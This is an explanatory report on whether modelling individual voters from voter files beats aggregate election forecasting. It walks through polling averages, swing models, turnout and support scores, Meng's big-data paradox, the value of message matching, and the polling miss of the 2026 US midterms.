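# How much individual-level voter modelling has outperformed aggregate political forecasting

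## Two ways to forecast and influence an election

Forecasters estimate the result of an election before the votes are counted, and campaigns try to change that result. For most of the history of polling, both relied on aggregate data such as the share of a sample that backs each party, the way a district voted last time, and the state of the economy. Over the past two decades, it has also become cheap enough for ordinary campaigns to use lists of named people, with estimates of how likely each person is to vote and whom they are likely to support.

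Campaigns, pollsters and AI companies now claim that modelling individual voters works better than relying on vote totals, both for predicting elections and for winning them. In this report, an *aggregate forecast* is made from totals, without modelling individual voters. An *individual-level model* predicts the turnout, vote or response of each person, or of narrowly defined types of person.

### Forecasts from totals

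The simplest aggregate forecast is a polling average. If three polls show a party ahead by 2, 4 and 6 points, its average lead is 4 points. Working forecasters weight and correct the polls first. FiftyPlusOne, an American site that forecast the 2026 congressional midterms, cuts a poll's weight as it ages, by about 3 percent a day early in the campaign and by 14 percent a day in the last two weeks. It also corrects for each pollster's habitual lean towards one party. Because a lean that shows up in two or three polls may be noise, the site corrects for only *n*/(*n* + 5) of the measured lean for a firm with *n* polls, which is half of it at five polls and over 90 percent at fifty.

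Polls run out quickly, though. Most of the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives never get a single public poll, so forecasters fall back on what they call fundamentals: how the seat voted before, whether the sitting member is running again, how the economy is doing. Some forecasts use hardly anything else. Tien and Lewis-Beck (2024), in *The Political Economy Model*, predict the share of the two-party vote that the president's party will win from two numbers available in the summer:

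vote = 37.60 + 0.28 × approval + 0.78 × growth

Approval is the president's July rating in the Gallup poll, and growth is the percentage change in gross national product over the first half of the year. In 2024 approval was 36 percent and growth was 0.48 percent, which gives a forecast of 48.1 percent for the Democrats. Kamala Harris got a little over 49. That is a good result for such a simple calculation, but partly a lucky one, since Tien and Lewis-Beck put an interval 11 points wide around their estimate. The economist Ray Fair leaves out even the approval rating. According to PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation*, his model has used no polling data since its first forecast, for the 1980 election.

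In countries that elect a parliament seat by seat, forecasters must also convert votes into seats. The traditional British method is *uniform national swing*, which assumes that each party's share changes by the same number of points in every constituency. If a party beat its main rival by 40 percent to 33 in a seat last time, and national polls now show the party down 5 points and the rival up 4, the method predicts that the rival will win the seat by 37 percent to 35. The forecaster repeats this for every constituency and counts the seats each party wins. Lib Dem Voice's *Back to Swing* (2010) writes the rule as *y* = *x* + *c*, where *x* is the old local share, *y* the new one and *c* the national change. The Conservative results across England in 1979 lie almost perfectly on that line, with *c* at about 8 points.

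Nobody thinks that every seat really moves alike. As Kellner (2014), in *Uniform swing, RIP*, points out, the working assumption is that the deviations are symmetrical: a seat that a party unexpectedly holds makes up for another that it unexpectedly loses. This is why the method has been better at the total number of seats than at naming the winner of any one of them. (Kellner was explaining why he expected the symmetry to break in 2015, when the Scottish National Party was surging in Scotland and nowhere else.)

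The rule can also produce impossible results. If a party falls 20 points nationally, the rule subtracts 20 points even where the party had only 15. Hanretty (2024), in *Why wait for Survation?*, calculated that a Conservative fall of that size would imply negative votes in almost ninety constituencies. The usual alternative is *proportional swing*, in which a party loses the same fraction of its vote everywhere. A party that drops from 40 to 35 percent nationally has lost an eighth of its support, so its vote in a stronghold falls from 60 percent to 52.5, compared with 55 under uniform swing.

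### Models of single voters

Most individual-level models in the United States are built from a *voter file*, a list of registered voters compiled from public records. The Orange County Registrar of Voters, in California, sells one with columns for name, address, date of birth, phone number, party and precinct. Buyers can add a history of the elections in which each person voted, and whether by mail or at a polling place. The file has no column for the candidate each person chose, because the ballot is secret. *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*, by Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues, describes in detail how commercial firms merge such lists into national files and add information from consumer data vendors, credit bureaus and political organisations.

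The consumer data that campaigns buy gets more attention than it deserves. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) reports that data on magazine subscriptions and car purchases is expensive and available for few people, and that most such variables add nothing to a model that already includes past behaviour. The most valuable thing campaigns buy tends to be an up-to-date phone number. Nickerson directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, so his scepticism draws on experience inside a campaign.

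Analysts use the file to produce scores, usually from 0 to 100. A *turnout score* estimates the probability that a person will vote, and past voting contributes most to it. A *support score* estimates the probability that the person backs a given party or candidate. The file doesn't record whom people voted for, so the campaign has to survey some of the people on it, fit a model that predicts their answers from the data in the file, and apply the model to everyone else.

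Adding up the scores gives a forecast. Here is an electorate of three:

| Voter | Chance of voting | Chance of supporting the party | Expected votes for the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.6 | | 0.73 |

The party can expect 0.73 of 1.6 votes, or about 46 percent. That is lower than its average support among the three people, 57 percent, because its most likely supporter will probably stay at home. A model can make the same calculation for types of people instead of named individuals. The best-known version is multilevel regression and poststratification (*MRP*), which uses a large survey to estimate opinion for each type of voter, then combines the estimates according to each type's share of the voters in each area.

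*Microtargeting* uses data about individuals to choose whom to contact or which message to send them. A campaign reminds people to vote if they have high support scores and middling turnout scores. It doesn't contact people with low support scores, because raising turnout among the other side's voters helps the opponent. People who are certain to vote don't need a reminder either, according to the Michigan Democratic Party's *New Municipal Turnout Score in VAN* (VAN is the software campaigners use to access the voter file). Campaigns can also use scores to choose the message. The Texas Democratic Party's *TDP VAN Targeting Scores* passes on national advice not to send explicitly pro-choice messages to anyone who scores below 70 on support for abortion rights.

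The two families overlap. Campaign analysts add precinct vote totals to each person's record, and Nickerson and Rogers report that this tends to make the scores more accurate. Most polls use a *likely-voter model*, a rule for deciding which respondents count as voters, and some of these rules use each respondent's voting history. An average of polls can therefore include errors about whether individuals will vote, even though the forecaster who computes it doesn't model individuals.

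### Prediction and persuasion

Whether detail about individuals improves prediction is a separate question from whether it improves persuasion (which here includes getting people to the polls), and answering one does not answer the other.

A support score can be accurate without identifying voters whom a campaign could persuade. A score of 50 means that half of the people with similar data on file support the party, not that each of them is undecided. The Michigan Democratic Party warns that such a group could be "50% left wing activists, 50% Tea Party Republicans", in which case there may be nobody in it whose mind a campaign could change.

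Turnout scores have the same gap. Suppose two people each have a 50 percent chance of voting. A visit from a canvasser would raise the first person's chance to 58 percent and do nothing for the second. A perfect turnout model gives both of them a 50. What the campaign needs to know is a difference:

effect = chance of voting if contacted − chance of voting if not contacted

A campaign can't observe the effect of a visit on any single person, because each person either got the visit or did not. It can check a turnout score against the voter file after election day, but to measure an effect it has to contact some people at random, leave others alone and compare the two groups. *Uplift models* use such experiments to try to predict the effect on each person. Nickerson and Rogers, who are generally enthusiastic about campaign data, say it is difficult to predict who will respond.

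A campaign can persuade voters without a good forecast, because its contact list mostly needs to rank voters in the right order, while a forecast needs the probabilities themselves to be right. If a turnout model puts every Democrat's chance of voting 5 points too low, the predicted result will be wrong, but a campaign that works down its list of Democrats from the top will still knock on the same doors. A forecast based on approval ratings and economic growth can come within a point or so of the result, but a campaign can't use it to choose which voters to call.

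### Measures of success

Six measures recur in the evidence. The first four grade forecasts, the fifth grades guesses about individuals, and the last belongs to persuasion.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the misses, whatever their direction | Misses of +1 and −5 points give 3 |
| Root-mean-square error | Square the misses, average them, take the square root | The same two misses give √13, about 3.6 |
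| Brier score | Average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not | A 79 percent forecast of something that happens scores 0.21², about 0.04 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Of 100 candidates with a stated 75 percent chance, about 75 win |
| Share classified correctly | Proportion of people for whom the model's best guess is right | The right party for 67 people in 100 is 67 percent |
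| Effect in percentage points | Rate among people contacted minus rate among comparable people not contacted | Turnout of 52 percent against 50 percent is an effect of 2 points |

Root-mean-square error gives large misses more weight than mean absolute error does. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, graded final polls in six close Senate races and found a mean absolute error of 2.10 points for *New York Times*/Siena. The root-mean-square error of the same six polls comes to 2.8 points, mostly because the Texas poll was off by 5 points.

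Both measures also depend on what the forecaster was predicting. Stevenson's errors are in the *margin* between two candidates, while Tien and Lewis-Beck's are in one party's *share* and average about 2.3 points over 19 elections. In a two-party race, every point one side gains is a point the other loses, so an error of 2.3 points in share is an error of 4.6 points in margin. For scale, Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, puts the typical miss of final polling averages since 1998 at about 2.8 points.

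The Brier score is easy to confuse with calibration, but it also rewards a forecaster for being confident and right. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) presents it as the standard test of calibration, with 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster and 0.25 for a guesser. But someone who gives heads a 50 percent chance on every coin toss is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25. Checking calibration separately can show that a forecaster is too timid. In FiftyPlusOne's tests on past elections, for example, candidates given a 75 percent chance won about 82 percent of the time.

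The share of people classified correctly means little without a baseline. Igielnik and colleagues found that commercial files had the right party for 67 percent of people on average, which is far better than a coin toss between two parties. The same accuracy would be worthless for predicting who votes in an election with 67 percent turnout, because guessing that everybody votes would match it.

### What a fair comparison needs

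Rival forecasts have to date from the same day to be comparable, because forecasts change as information arrives, even when the model stays the same. In October 2025 a midterm model by Lewis-Beck and Tien implied that the Republicans would lose 28 House seats, and by February 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan, it implied 49. Estimates from models of voters change in a similar way. In *Why is the MRP so variable*, Hanretty (2024) fitted the same simple regression to successive British surveys. In early 2014 an extra point of past Liberal Democrat strength in a constituency added only a third of a point to the party's predicted share there. Under uniform swing it would add a full point, and the estimates generally moved much closer to that around elections.

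Tests on past elections can have the same problem in a less visible form, because the model may use information that only became available later. Tien and Lewis-Beck predict each past election with an equation fitted to all the others, including later ones, and by that test their model missed 2020 by 2.4 points. The forecast they published that year missed by 4.4 points. To avoid this problem when testing a forecast for July 2018, FiftyPlusOne gives its model only the polls, ratings and fundraising totals that existed in July 2018.

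The forecasts being compared must also be for the same outcome. A seat total, a national vote share and the winner of each seat are different targets, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. The choice of races also matters. *New York Times*/Siena came first in Stevenson's ranking and AtlasIntel second, with 2.42 points. InsiderAdvantage, further down, had polled only four of the six races. On those four, AtlasIntel's average miss is about 1.4 points and *New York Times*/Siena's is 1.8, which puts AtlasIntel ahead of *New York Times*/Siena.

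Finally, a detailed model needs to be compared with a simple one that uses the same polls, because otherwise its accuracy may reflect a good survey rather than good modelling. Before the British election of 2024, the pollster Survation published an MRP forecast of 484 Labour seats. John Curtice had applied uniform swing to the average vote shares from several MRP models, which gave 370, as Hanretty reported in defending the Survation figure. Labour won 411. The two forecasts used different vote shares, so the gap of 114 seats is only a rough measure of what the constituency detail contributed, but it is still far more informative than a comparison with another pollster's survey.

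Studies of persuasion also need a simple baseline. An experiment that compares a tailored message with no message measures the value of contacting voters at all. To measure what personal data adds, an experiment has to compare the tailored message with the best single message the campaign would have sent to everyone, or compare contacts chosen by a model with contacts chosen by a rule that needs no model.

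## Why more detail about individuals need not improve the total

A forecast of an election total can be accurate even if the model behind it is wrong about many voters, as long as its mistakes in one direction offset its mistakes in the other.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In a hypothetical electorate of 100,000 people, 52 percent back candidate A and the rest back B. A model that misclassifies 20 percent of each side puts A's support at 51.2 percent, because most of its errors cancel out. Another model is right about 95 percent of people, but all its errors misclassify A voters as B voters, so it puts A at 47 percent and predicts the wrong winner.

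| | Model right about 80% | Model right about 95% |
|---|---|---|
| A voters counted for B | 10,400 | 5,000 |
| B voters counted for A | 9,600 | 0 |
| Predicted votes for A | 51,200 | 47,000 |
| Predicted share for A | 51.2% | 47.0% |

The less accurate model misses the total by 0.8 points. The more accurate one misses it by 5 and names the wrong winner.

Larger numbers help only with errors that are independent of one another. If errors about individuals have a standard deviation *s* and an average correlation *r* between any two people, then for *N* people

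variance of the average error = *s*² × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × *r*]

If a model gives each voter a 50 percent chance of backing A, its prediction for each person will be off by 50 points however they vote. With 100,000 voters and independent errors, A's predicted vote share is typically off by 0.16 points. A correlation of 0.001 between voters' errors raises that to 1.6 points, and the error remains about 1.6 points even with a million voters.

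Analysts usually grade models person by person, which can favour a model that is worse at predicting the total. *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction* (Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman, 2024) gives an example with two people whose true values are both 0. One model predicts 0 and 1, and the other predicts −2 and 2. The first has the lower average squared error, 0.5 against 4, but it puts the average of the two people at 0.5, while the second gets the average exactly right. To grade a total, an analyst has to add up the errors before squaring, because squaring each error first removes the plus and minus signs that let errors cancel.

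The share of people classified correctly can mislead in the same way. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev point out in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* that the rule "war never occurs" is right for over 99 percent of pairs of countries in any given year, yet it puts the number of wars at zero. They also give the example of a spam filter. People mind losing a real email more than seeing some spam, so engineers tune the filter to let doubtful messages through, and the spam folder then understates how much spam arrives. A campaign that tuned its support model to avoid reminding opponents to vote would undercount its own supporters for the same reason.

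One way round the problem is to estimate the proportions directly, without classifying individual cases. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, did this to estimate what share of a set of documents falls into each category. Their method measures how often patterns of words occur in each category of a hand-labelled set, then finds the mix of categories that would best reproduce the frequencies in the unlabelled set. Jerzak and colleagues build on this method.

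### Meng's result on large, biased samples

Surveys can have a shared error even if they record every answer correctly, because the people who respond may differ from the people who don't. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much damage this does. For any sample,

error of the sample average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

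Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the thing measured, which is 0.5 for an evenly split vote. The remaining term, *ρ*, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation across the whole population between responding to the survey and backing the candidate. The formula is exact, assuming only that respondents report their choices accurately. In a random sample *ρ* is close to zero, typically about 1/√*N* in magnitude, where *N* is now the size of the population. For the 231.6 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016, that is roughly 0.00007.

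Meng then imagined pooling all the polls from the last weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, and guessed that they might cover 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million responses. To find a realistic *ρ*, Meng compared a large academic survey of that election, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, with the results in each state. For Hillary Clinton's voters the correlation was about zero. For Donald Trump's it was about −0.005, which gives

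error = −0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

So if Trump's true support were 50 percent, 47.5 percent of the pooled responses would favor him. A random sample of (0.5/0.025)² = 400 people has a typical error of the same 2.5 points, and in that sense the 2.3 million responses carry about as much information as 400 random ones. The conventional margin of error would be 0.06 points for the pool and 5 points for the random sample.

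The seemingly negligible correlation means that about 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else. If the two groups keep responding in that ratio, a pool ten times as large will still put Trump's support at 47.5 percent, but with a smaller stated margin of error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Two very large American surveys of Covid vaccination had the same problem. According to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), the confidence intervals of the one run through Facebook were so narrow that they had essentially no chance of containing the true rate.

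The figure of 400 is for raw data, but pollsters weight their data before publishing. Meng left the weights out to measure who responds. Weighting often reduces the error, but Meng doubts that it can bring *ρ* close to the level of a random sample. Even with a response gap a tenth as large, the pool would be only as accurate as 40,000 random responses. Its real margin of error would be half a point, which still matters in a close race.

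The 2024 edition of the same academic survey shows that a carefully assembled sample may help little. Its organisers drew a target list of adults from census data and matched each one to the available member of an online panel who was most similar in traits such as gender and race. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's formula to the 60,000 people they chose, before any weighting. Among likely voters, the correlation for Trump was −0.0030, somewhat smaller in size than in 2016 but again negative. Among all respondents, the 4,222 people in Texas were only as informative as a random sample of 19, and the 88 in Wyoming were as informative as a random sample of 17.

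Chooi also tried a correction that needs no more detail about individuals. Chooi used the average correlation and turnout from 2016 to estimate the error for each state in 2024, then subtracted it. This cut the root-mean-square error for Trump's share from 13 points to 5. It worked because Trump's voters avoided the survey to a similar degree in both years, and Chooi warns that the next election may differ.

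### When detail does help

Detail can remove a shared error if the analyst has data on whatever makes respondents differ from voters as a whole. Suppose that graduates are 40 percent of voters and back A at 40 percent, while other voters back A at 60 percent. A's total is 52 percent. If graduates make up 60 percent of the people who answer a poll, the raw result is 48 percent. Estimating support in each group and weighting the groups by their true shares of voters gives the correct 52 percent. Splitting the sample by car ownership as well would not improve the total if owners and non-owners were equally likely to answer, even if car ownership predicted votes well.

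Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Using leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested this with simulations. They created 100 artificial populations of 10,000 people, drew a biased sample of 1,000 from each, and fitted models with different combinations of four traits. One trait strongly affected both the outcome and a person's chance of being sampled. Another affected the outcome just as strongly but had little to do with who was sampled. The two traits were equally useful for predicting individuals across the population. For the population total, models with the first trait but not the second did almost as well as the full model, while models with the second but not the first did clearly worse. So the most useful variable for estimating a total may not be the one that best predicts individual votes.

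The difficulty is that the analyst needs to measure that variable, and also to know how common it is in the population. Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026* (2026) argues that polls underestimated Trump in 2016, 2020 and 2024 largely because Republicans with little trust in institutions rarely answer surveys. They are also more loyal. Of Trump's 2016 voters, 90 percent of those with no trust in the news media stayed with Trump in 2020, against 66 percent of those with at least a moderate amount. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that these two groups were equal in size. Trump would have kept 78 percent of the 2016 vote. A poll with the right number of past Trump voters, but only a quarter of them from the distrustful group, would show 72 percent. Since Trump had won 46 percent of the vote in 2016, those 6 points are worth nearly 3 points of the national vote, and weighting by past vote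 can't recover them. (No census counts how many people distrust the media, which makes this one harder to fix than a surplus of graduates.)

Small areas are a more straightforward case. A survey of 10,000 people spread over the 650 British constituencies has about 15 respondents in each, with a margin of error of about 26 points. That is too few for the errors to cancel, so the analyst has to borrow information from similar people elsewhere. Estimating smaller groups also changes which variables matter. In the simulations by Kuh and colleagues, the trait that was nearly irrelevant to the total became important for estimating opinion within the groups it defined.

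Detail can also show movements that a national total hides. If A loses 9 points among graduates and gains 6 among everyone else in the earlier electorate with 40 percent graduates, A's national share doesn't change, so uniform national swing predicts no change in any constituency. But A falls by 4.5 points in a constituency where 70 percent of voters are graduates, and rises by 3 where only 20 percent are. A forecaster therefore needs to model the two groups separately to predict the winner in each constituency, but not to predict the national share.

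### The gain from matching messages

Persuasion needs a different calculation. Let the effect of a message on a person be the change it makes in that person's probability of supporting the candidate. The most a campaign can gain by choosing messages individually, compared with sending everyone the same one, is

gain from matching = average effect of each person's best message − average effect of the best single message

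Health economists use the same quantity. Basu and Meltzer (2007) developed it in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care* to put a value on fitting care to each patient instead of choosing the treatment that works best on average.

Tailoring messages to individuals gains nothing if one message is best for everyone, even if people differ enormously in how strongly they respond. If a message moves some voters by 5 points and others not at all, the campaign has good reason to choose carefully whom to contact, but a second message helps only if it works better on some voters.

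Here is a case in which matching does pay, with two groups of equal size and effects in percentage points:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Message B | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Best message for each group | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 |

Sending A to everyone gains 2.0 points and perfect matching gains 2.75, so the personal data adds 0.75 points.

Real campaigns have to guess who belongs to which group. If they guess correctly for a fraction *q* of each group, the average effect is

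½ × [3*q* + 1(1 − *q*)] + ½ × [2.5*q* + 1(1 − *q*)] = 1 + 1.75*q*

With 80 percent of people classified correctly, matching yields 2.4 points, so errors remove almost half of the possible gain over message A. At 4/7 accuracy, or about 57 percent, matching yields 2.0 points, the same as message A. Below that, it yields less than message A, and assigning people by coin toss would yield 1.875 points.

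In the forecasting example, a 20 percent error rate shifted the forecast total by less than a point because the mistakes offset each other. Mistakes in matching messages to voters add up instead, because every voter who gets the wrong message is a loss, whichever group they are in. This can reverse the ranking of two models. If the two groups were the supporters of A and of B in the first example, the model that was right about 95 percent of people would be much better for choosing messages, even though it predicted the wrong winner.

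A careful campaign can avoid the harm by sending message B only to people who are more than 57 percent likely to belong to group 2, and message A to everybody else. It should also compare the price of the data with the price of more contacts. At 80 percent accuracy, matching raises the effect from 2.0 to 2.4 points. Sending message A to 20 percent more people would produce the same total effect, provided there are enough similar people left to reach.

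All of this assumes that the campaign knows the effects in the table, and learning them can take a very large experiment. In group 2 the messages differ by 1.5 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small in a yes-or-no answer, at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment needs more than 17,000 people per message in that group alone. In a smaller experiment, chance will often make B look better for some group when A is better for everyone, and a campaign that acts on the result will lose votes. Dividing voters more finely raises the theoretical gain but leaves fewer people in each group from whom to learn the effects. The effects may also vary little between voters. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa 2021) describes the effects of political advertisements in earlier research as small and uniform. If they are uniform across voters, the best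 single message is already close to the best message for each person.

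## Checks of voter-file predictions against who voted

Analysts can check a turnout score against the official record of who voted. The best available test of a support score is to compare it with survey responses.

### How a score is built

A support score starts from a survey, and the analyst has to find each respondent in the voter file, usually by name, address and date of birth. When Igielnik and colleagues gave five commercial vendors the details of 3,985 members of a national survey panel, each vendor found between 50 and 79 percent of them. Of panelists aged 65 or over, 59 percent appeared in all five files, compared with 22 percent of those under 30 and 14 percent of people who had moved within the past year. A model built on the matched respondents therefore over-represents older people and people who had not moved recently.

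The analyst then chooses predictors. These have to exist for everyone on the list, so answers to survey questions don't qualify, however revealing they are. The usual candidates are past turnout, party registration, age, sex, race and neighbourhood. A common way to combine them is logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a person, and converts the total *s* into a probability:

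probability = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*))

Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce the survey answers.

A turnout score doesn't need a survey, since the file already contains the outcome. Pew Research Center's *Can Likely Voter Models Be Improved?* (2016) gives enough detail about 2,424 registered voters to build a very small one. Of those with a record of voting in the 2010 midterms, 84 percent voted in 2014. Of those without, 36 percent did. With the 2010 record as the only predictor, the model is

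*s* = −0.58 + 2.23 × (1 if the person voted in 2010, otherwise 0)

which gives everybody a score of either 84 or 36. Commercial models use more predictors, and vendors keep the details secret, but the main assumption is the same. An analyst who used this model in 2018 would be assuming that a missed midterm meant as much in 2018 as it had in 2014.

### Past voting and people's own predictions

An alternative to a score is to ask people whether they will vote. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared the answers in 29,403 telephone interviews from seven surveys with official turnout records. Many people who said they would vote did not. Many who said they would not vote did so (between 29 and 56 percent, according to an earlier version of the paper). Records of past voting predicted turnout substantially better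 than people's own predictions did.

Relying on whether people say they will vote also gives a misleading picture of the electorate. Black, younger and non-partisan respondents were more likely than white, older and partisan ones to say they would vote and then not vote. A pollster who relied on these answers would expect voters and non-voters to look much alike, but voters were older, whiter and more partisan.

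The 2014 data from Pew Research Center show how much a single item of information is worth:

| Registered voters | Share of sample | Share who voted in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would definitely vote | 70% | 77% |
| Said they would probably vote | 20% | 36% |
| Voted in 2012 | 78% | 75% |
| No record of voting in 2012 | 22% | 21% |
| Voted in 2010 | 55% | 84% |
| No record of voting in 2010 | 45% | 36% |

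Turnout in this sample was 63 percent, so guessing that everybody votes is right 63 percent of the time. Guessing that only people who voted in 2012 will vote is right 76 percent of the time. Using the 2010 record or the answer "definitely" instead is right about 75 percent of the time. So a record of one past election predicts individual turnout no better than a stated intention, and the advantage that Rogers and Aida found for voting records probably depends on having records from several elections.

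The two predictors were equally accurate, but the 2010 voting record gave a better forecast. Weighting respondents by the turnout rate for their stated intention puts the Democrats about 4 points ahead, while weighting them by the rate for their 2010 record puts the parties about level. Among respondents who voted, the Republicans were 3 points ahead. The 2010 record came closer because it was related to party as well as to turnout. People who had voted in 2010 preferred the Republicans by 6 points, while people who had not voted preferred the Democrats by 19.

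Commercial turnout scores vary widely in quality. Igielnik and colleagues sorted their panelists into four equal groups by the scores that vendors had assigned before the 2016 election. In one vendor's lowest group, the average score was 51 and 47 percent voted. In another's, the average score was 27 and 68 percent voted. (People who join survey panels tend to be keen voters, and taking surveys may make them keener, so some underestimation is no surprise.)

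Among panelists who said they had voted, Hillary Clinton led by 7 points. Weighting by the vendors' turnout predictions cut her lead to 3 or 4 points, close to the actual 2. Even the second vendor's scores, which were off by 41 points for its least likely voters, gave a lead of 4. Hindsight may have helped, since the comparison, according to a note, includes only panelists with a record of having voted.

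The official record also has errors. About 12 percent of eligible panelists said they had voted in 2016 but had no record of it in any of the five files. Some researchers blame bad matches and faulty records. Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012), in *Validation*, checked a national survey against official records for the first time in over twenty years and concluded that most such people hadn't voted. The group matters for polls either way, because it backed Clinton over Donald Trump by 56 percent to 35, while confirmed voters backed her by only 48 to 45.

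Vendors also lose the voting histories of people who move or change their names. In the five files, the panelists' recorded turnout was 3 to 9 points higher in 2016 than in 2012, although national turnout rose by only 1 point. A regular voter whose history is lost after a recent move can get the turnout score of someone who rarely votes.

### Party registration, demographics and consumer data

Eitan Hersh's *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) argues that campaigns know voters largely through the records that state law makes available, so a campaign can know much more about voters in one state than in another. Party registration is the most useful public record for a support score, but according to Igielnik and colleagues, roughly half of American adults live in states that don't collect it. The Voting Rights Act required voter rolls to list race in only 16 states or parts of states, mostly in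 the South, and elsewhere vendors often infer it from surnames and neighbourhoods.

Vendors predict party registration where it is missing. TargetSmart's *Understanding modeled data* describes a model trained on survey answers and cautions customers against treating its output as a prediction of votes. Such party labels were 67 percent accurate on average, ranging from 59 percent for the worst vendor to 76 percent for the best. The best vendor correctly labelled 85 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. The worst labelled 20 percent of panelists as independents, although only 3 percent said they leaned towards neither party.

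Demographics are a poor substitute for party affiliation in predicting how people vote. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, fitted models to a long-running academic survey of American elections from 1952 to 2020, then tested them on the fifth of respondents they had held back each year. Age, gender, race, education and income correctly predicted the choice between the two main presidential candidates for 63.9 percent of people. Adding religion, marital status, work and similar traits raised this to 67.4 percent. Guessing that everyone backed the popular-vote winner would have been right about 54 percent of the time on average over the period. A flexible machine-learning method did no better than logistic regression, and the best demographic model mispredicted 34 percent of voters in 2020.

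Accuracy rose sharply when Kim and Zilinsky added people's party identification, but further information contributed little, even people's opinions on current issues. Magazine subscriptions or car purchases would therefore probably do little to improve a support score, as Nickerson and Rogers had found inside campaigns.

Much of the purchased data is also wrong or missing. The files that Igielnik and colleagues tested had the correct level of education for only 51 percent of people on average, counting missing entries as errors. They placed 37 percent in the correct one of four income brackets, while random guessing would get 25 percent. Kim and Zilinsky used people's own answers, so a model that relies on a vendor's guesses about education and income should do worse than theirs.

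### From scores to a forecast

Pollsters can use turnout probabilities as a cut-off or as weights. With a cut-off, they rank respondents by likelihood of voting and count only those above a chosen line. With weights, they count everyone in proportion to that likelihood, so a person with a 30 percent chance of voting counts as 0.3 of a voter. The polling firm Echelon Insights warns that a cut-off makes the result very sensitive to where the line falls.

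Pew Research Center tested this with an index that Gallup developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Respondents get a point for each of seven answers that suggest they will vote, such as having thought a lot about the election. Counting only the top 60 percent of registered voters gave a tie between the parties in 2014, while counting only the top 45 percent gave the Republicans a 5-point lead. The 60 percent cutoff excluded everyone who scored 5 or less, a group that included 22 percent of actual voters.

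Pew tried 16 models on the same interviews. Some used logistic regression. Others used a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits people into groups with similar turnout. The figures below are the leads these models gave, where R is Republican and D is Democratic. A perfect model would have given R+3, the lead in the same survey among people who later voted.

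| Model | Seven questions only | With demographics and politics | With official voting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup index, cut-off | Tie | | R+1 |
| Logistic regression, cut-off | D+2 | R+2 | R+2 |
| Random forest, cut-off | R+1 | R+7 | R+6 |
| Logistic regression, weights | D+2 | R+2 | Tie |
| Random forest, weights | R+1 | R+6 | R+3 |

Weighting by a vendor's ready-made turnout score gave R+4. The interviews were the same each time, so the whole range, from D+2 to R+7, comes from different ways of predicting who would vote.

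With voting records, the average distance from R+3 fell from 3.4 points to 1.8. But this was close to a best case, because the regression and random-forest models learned their weights from 2014 turnout and were then used to predict the same election. Models that gave less weight to infrequent voters were also bound to do well that year, because turnout was unusually low and 73 percent of registered voters who supported a Republican voted, compared with 61 percent of those who supported a Democrat.

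The *New York Times* ran a similar exercise in public in September 2016. It gave four other teams of pollsters the raw interviews from its poll of 867 likely voters in Florida, and each team decided how to weight the responses and identify likely voters. The five estimates, including the newspaper's own, ranged from Clinton ahead by 4 points to Trump ahead by 1. Trump won the state by about 1 point. The 5-point spread is as large as many polling errors, and pollsters' published margins of error don't include it.

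### The polling miss of 2026

In the November 2026 midterms, the polls erred in the opposite direction. In the last three weeks of the campaign, polls asking which party people would back for the House of Representatives had the Democrats about 9 points ahead. By mid-November, the count pointed to a Democratic lead of about 14 points. Morris calculates that the Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points across the national House vote and the individual races that were almost fully counted. That is the fourth-largest miss in a series going back to 1998, and the first since 2012 in which the polls underestimated Democrats overall.

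Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared final averages from the site RealClearPolling with the count on the day after the election. These were some of the largest gaps:

| Race | Final polling average | Count on 4 November | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | D+2.6 | D+12.1 | 9.5 |
| Georgia, Senate | D+8.6 | D+18.0 | 9.4 |
| Texas, governor | R+2.3 | D+7.1 | 9.4 |
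| North Carolina, Senate | D+11.0 | D+19.6 | 8.6 |
| South Carolina, Senate | R+2.6 | D+4.4 | 7.0 |

Democrats outperformed their polls in 18 of the 22 Senate races that Morris examined. Small samples alone would have produced misses in both directions, so the polls must have shared some error.

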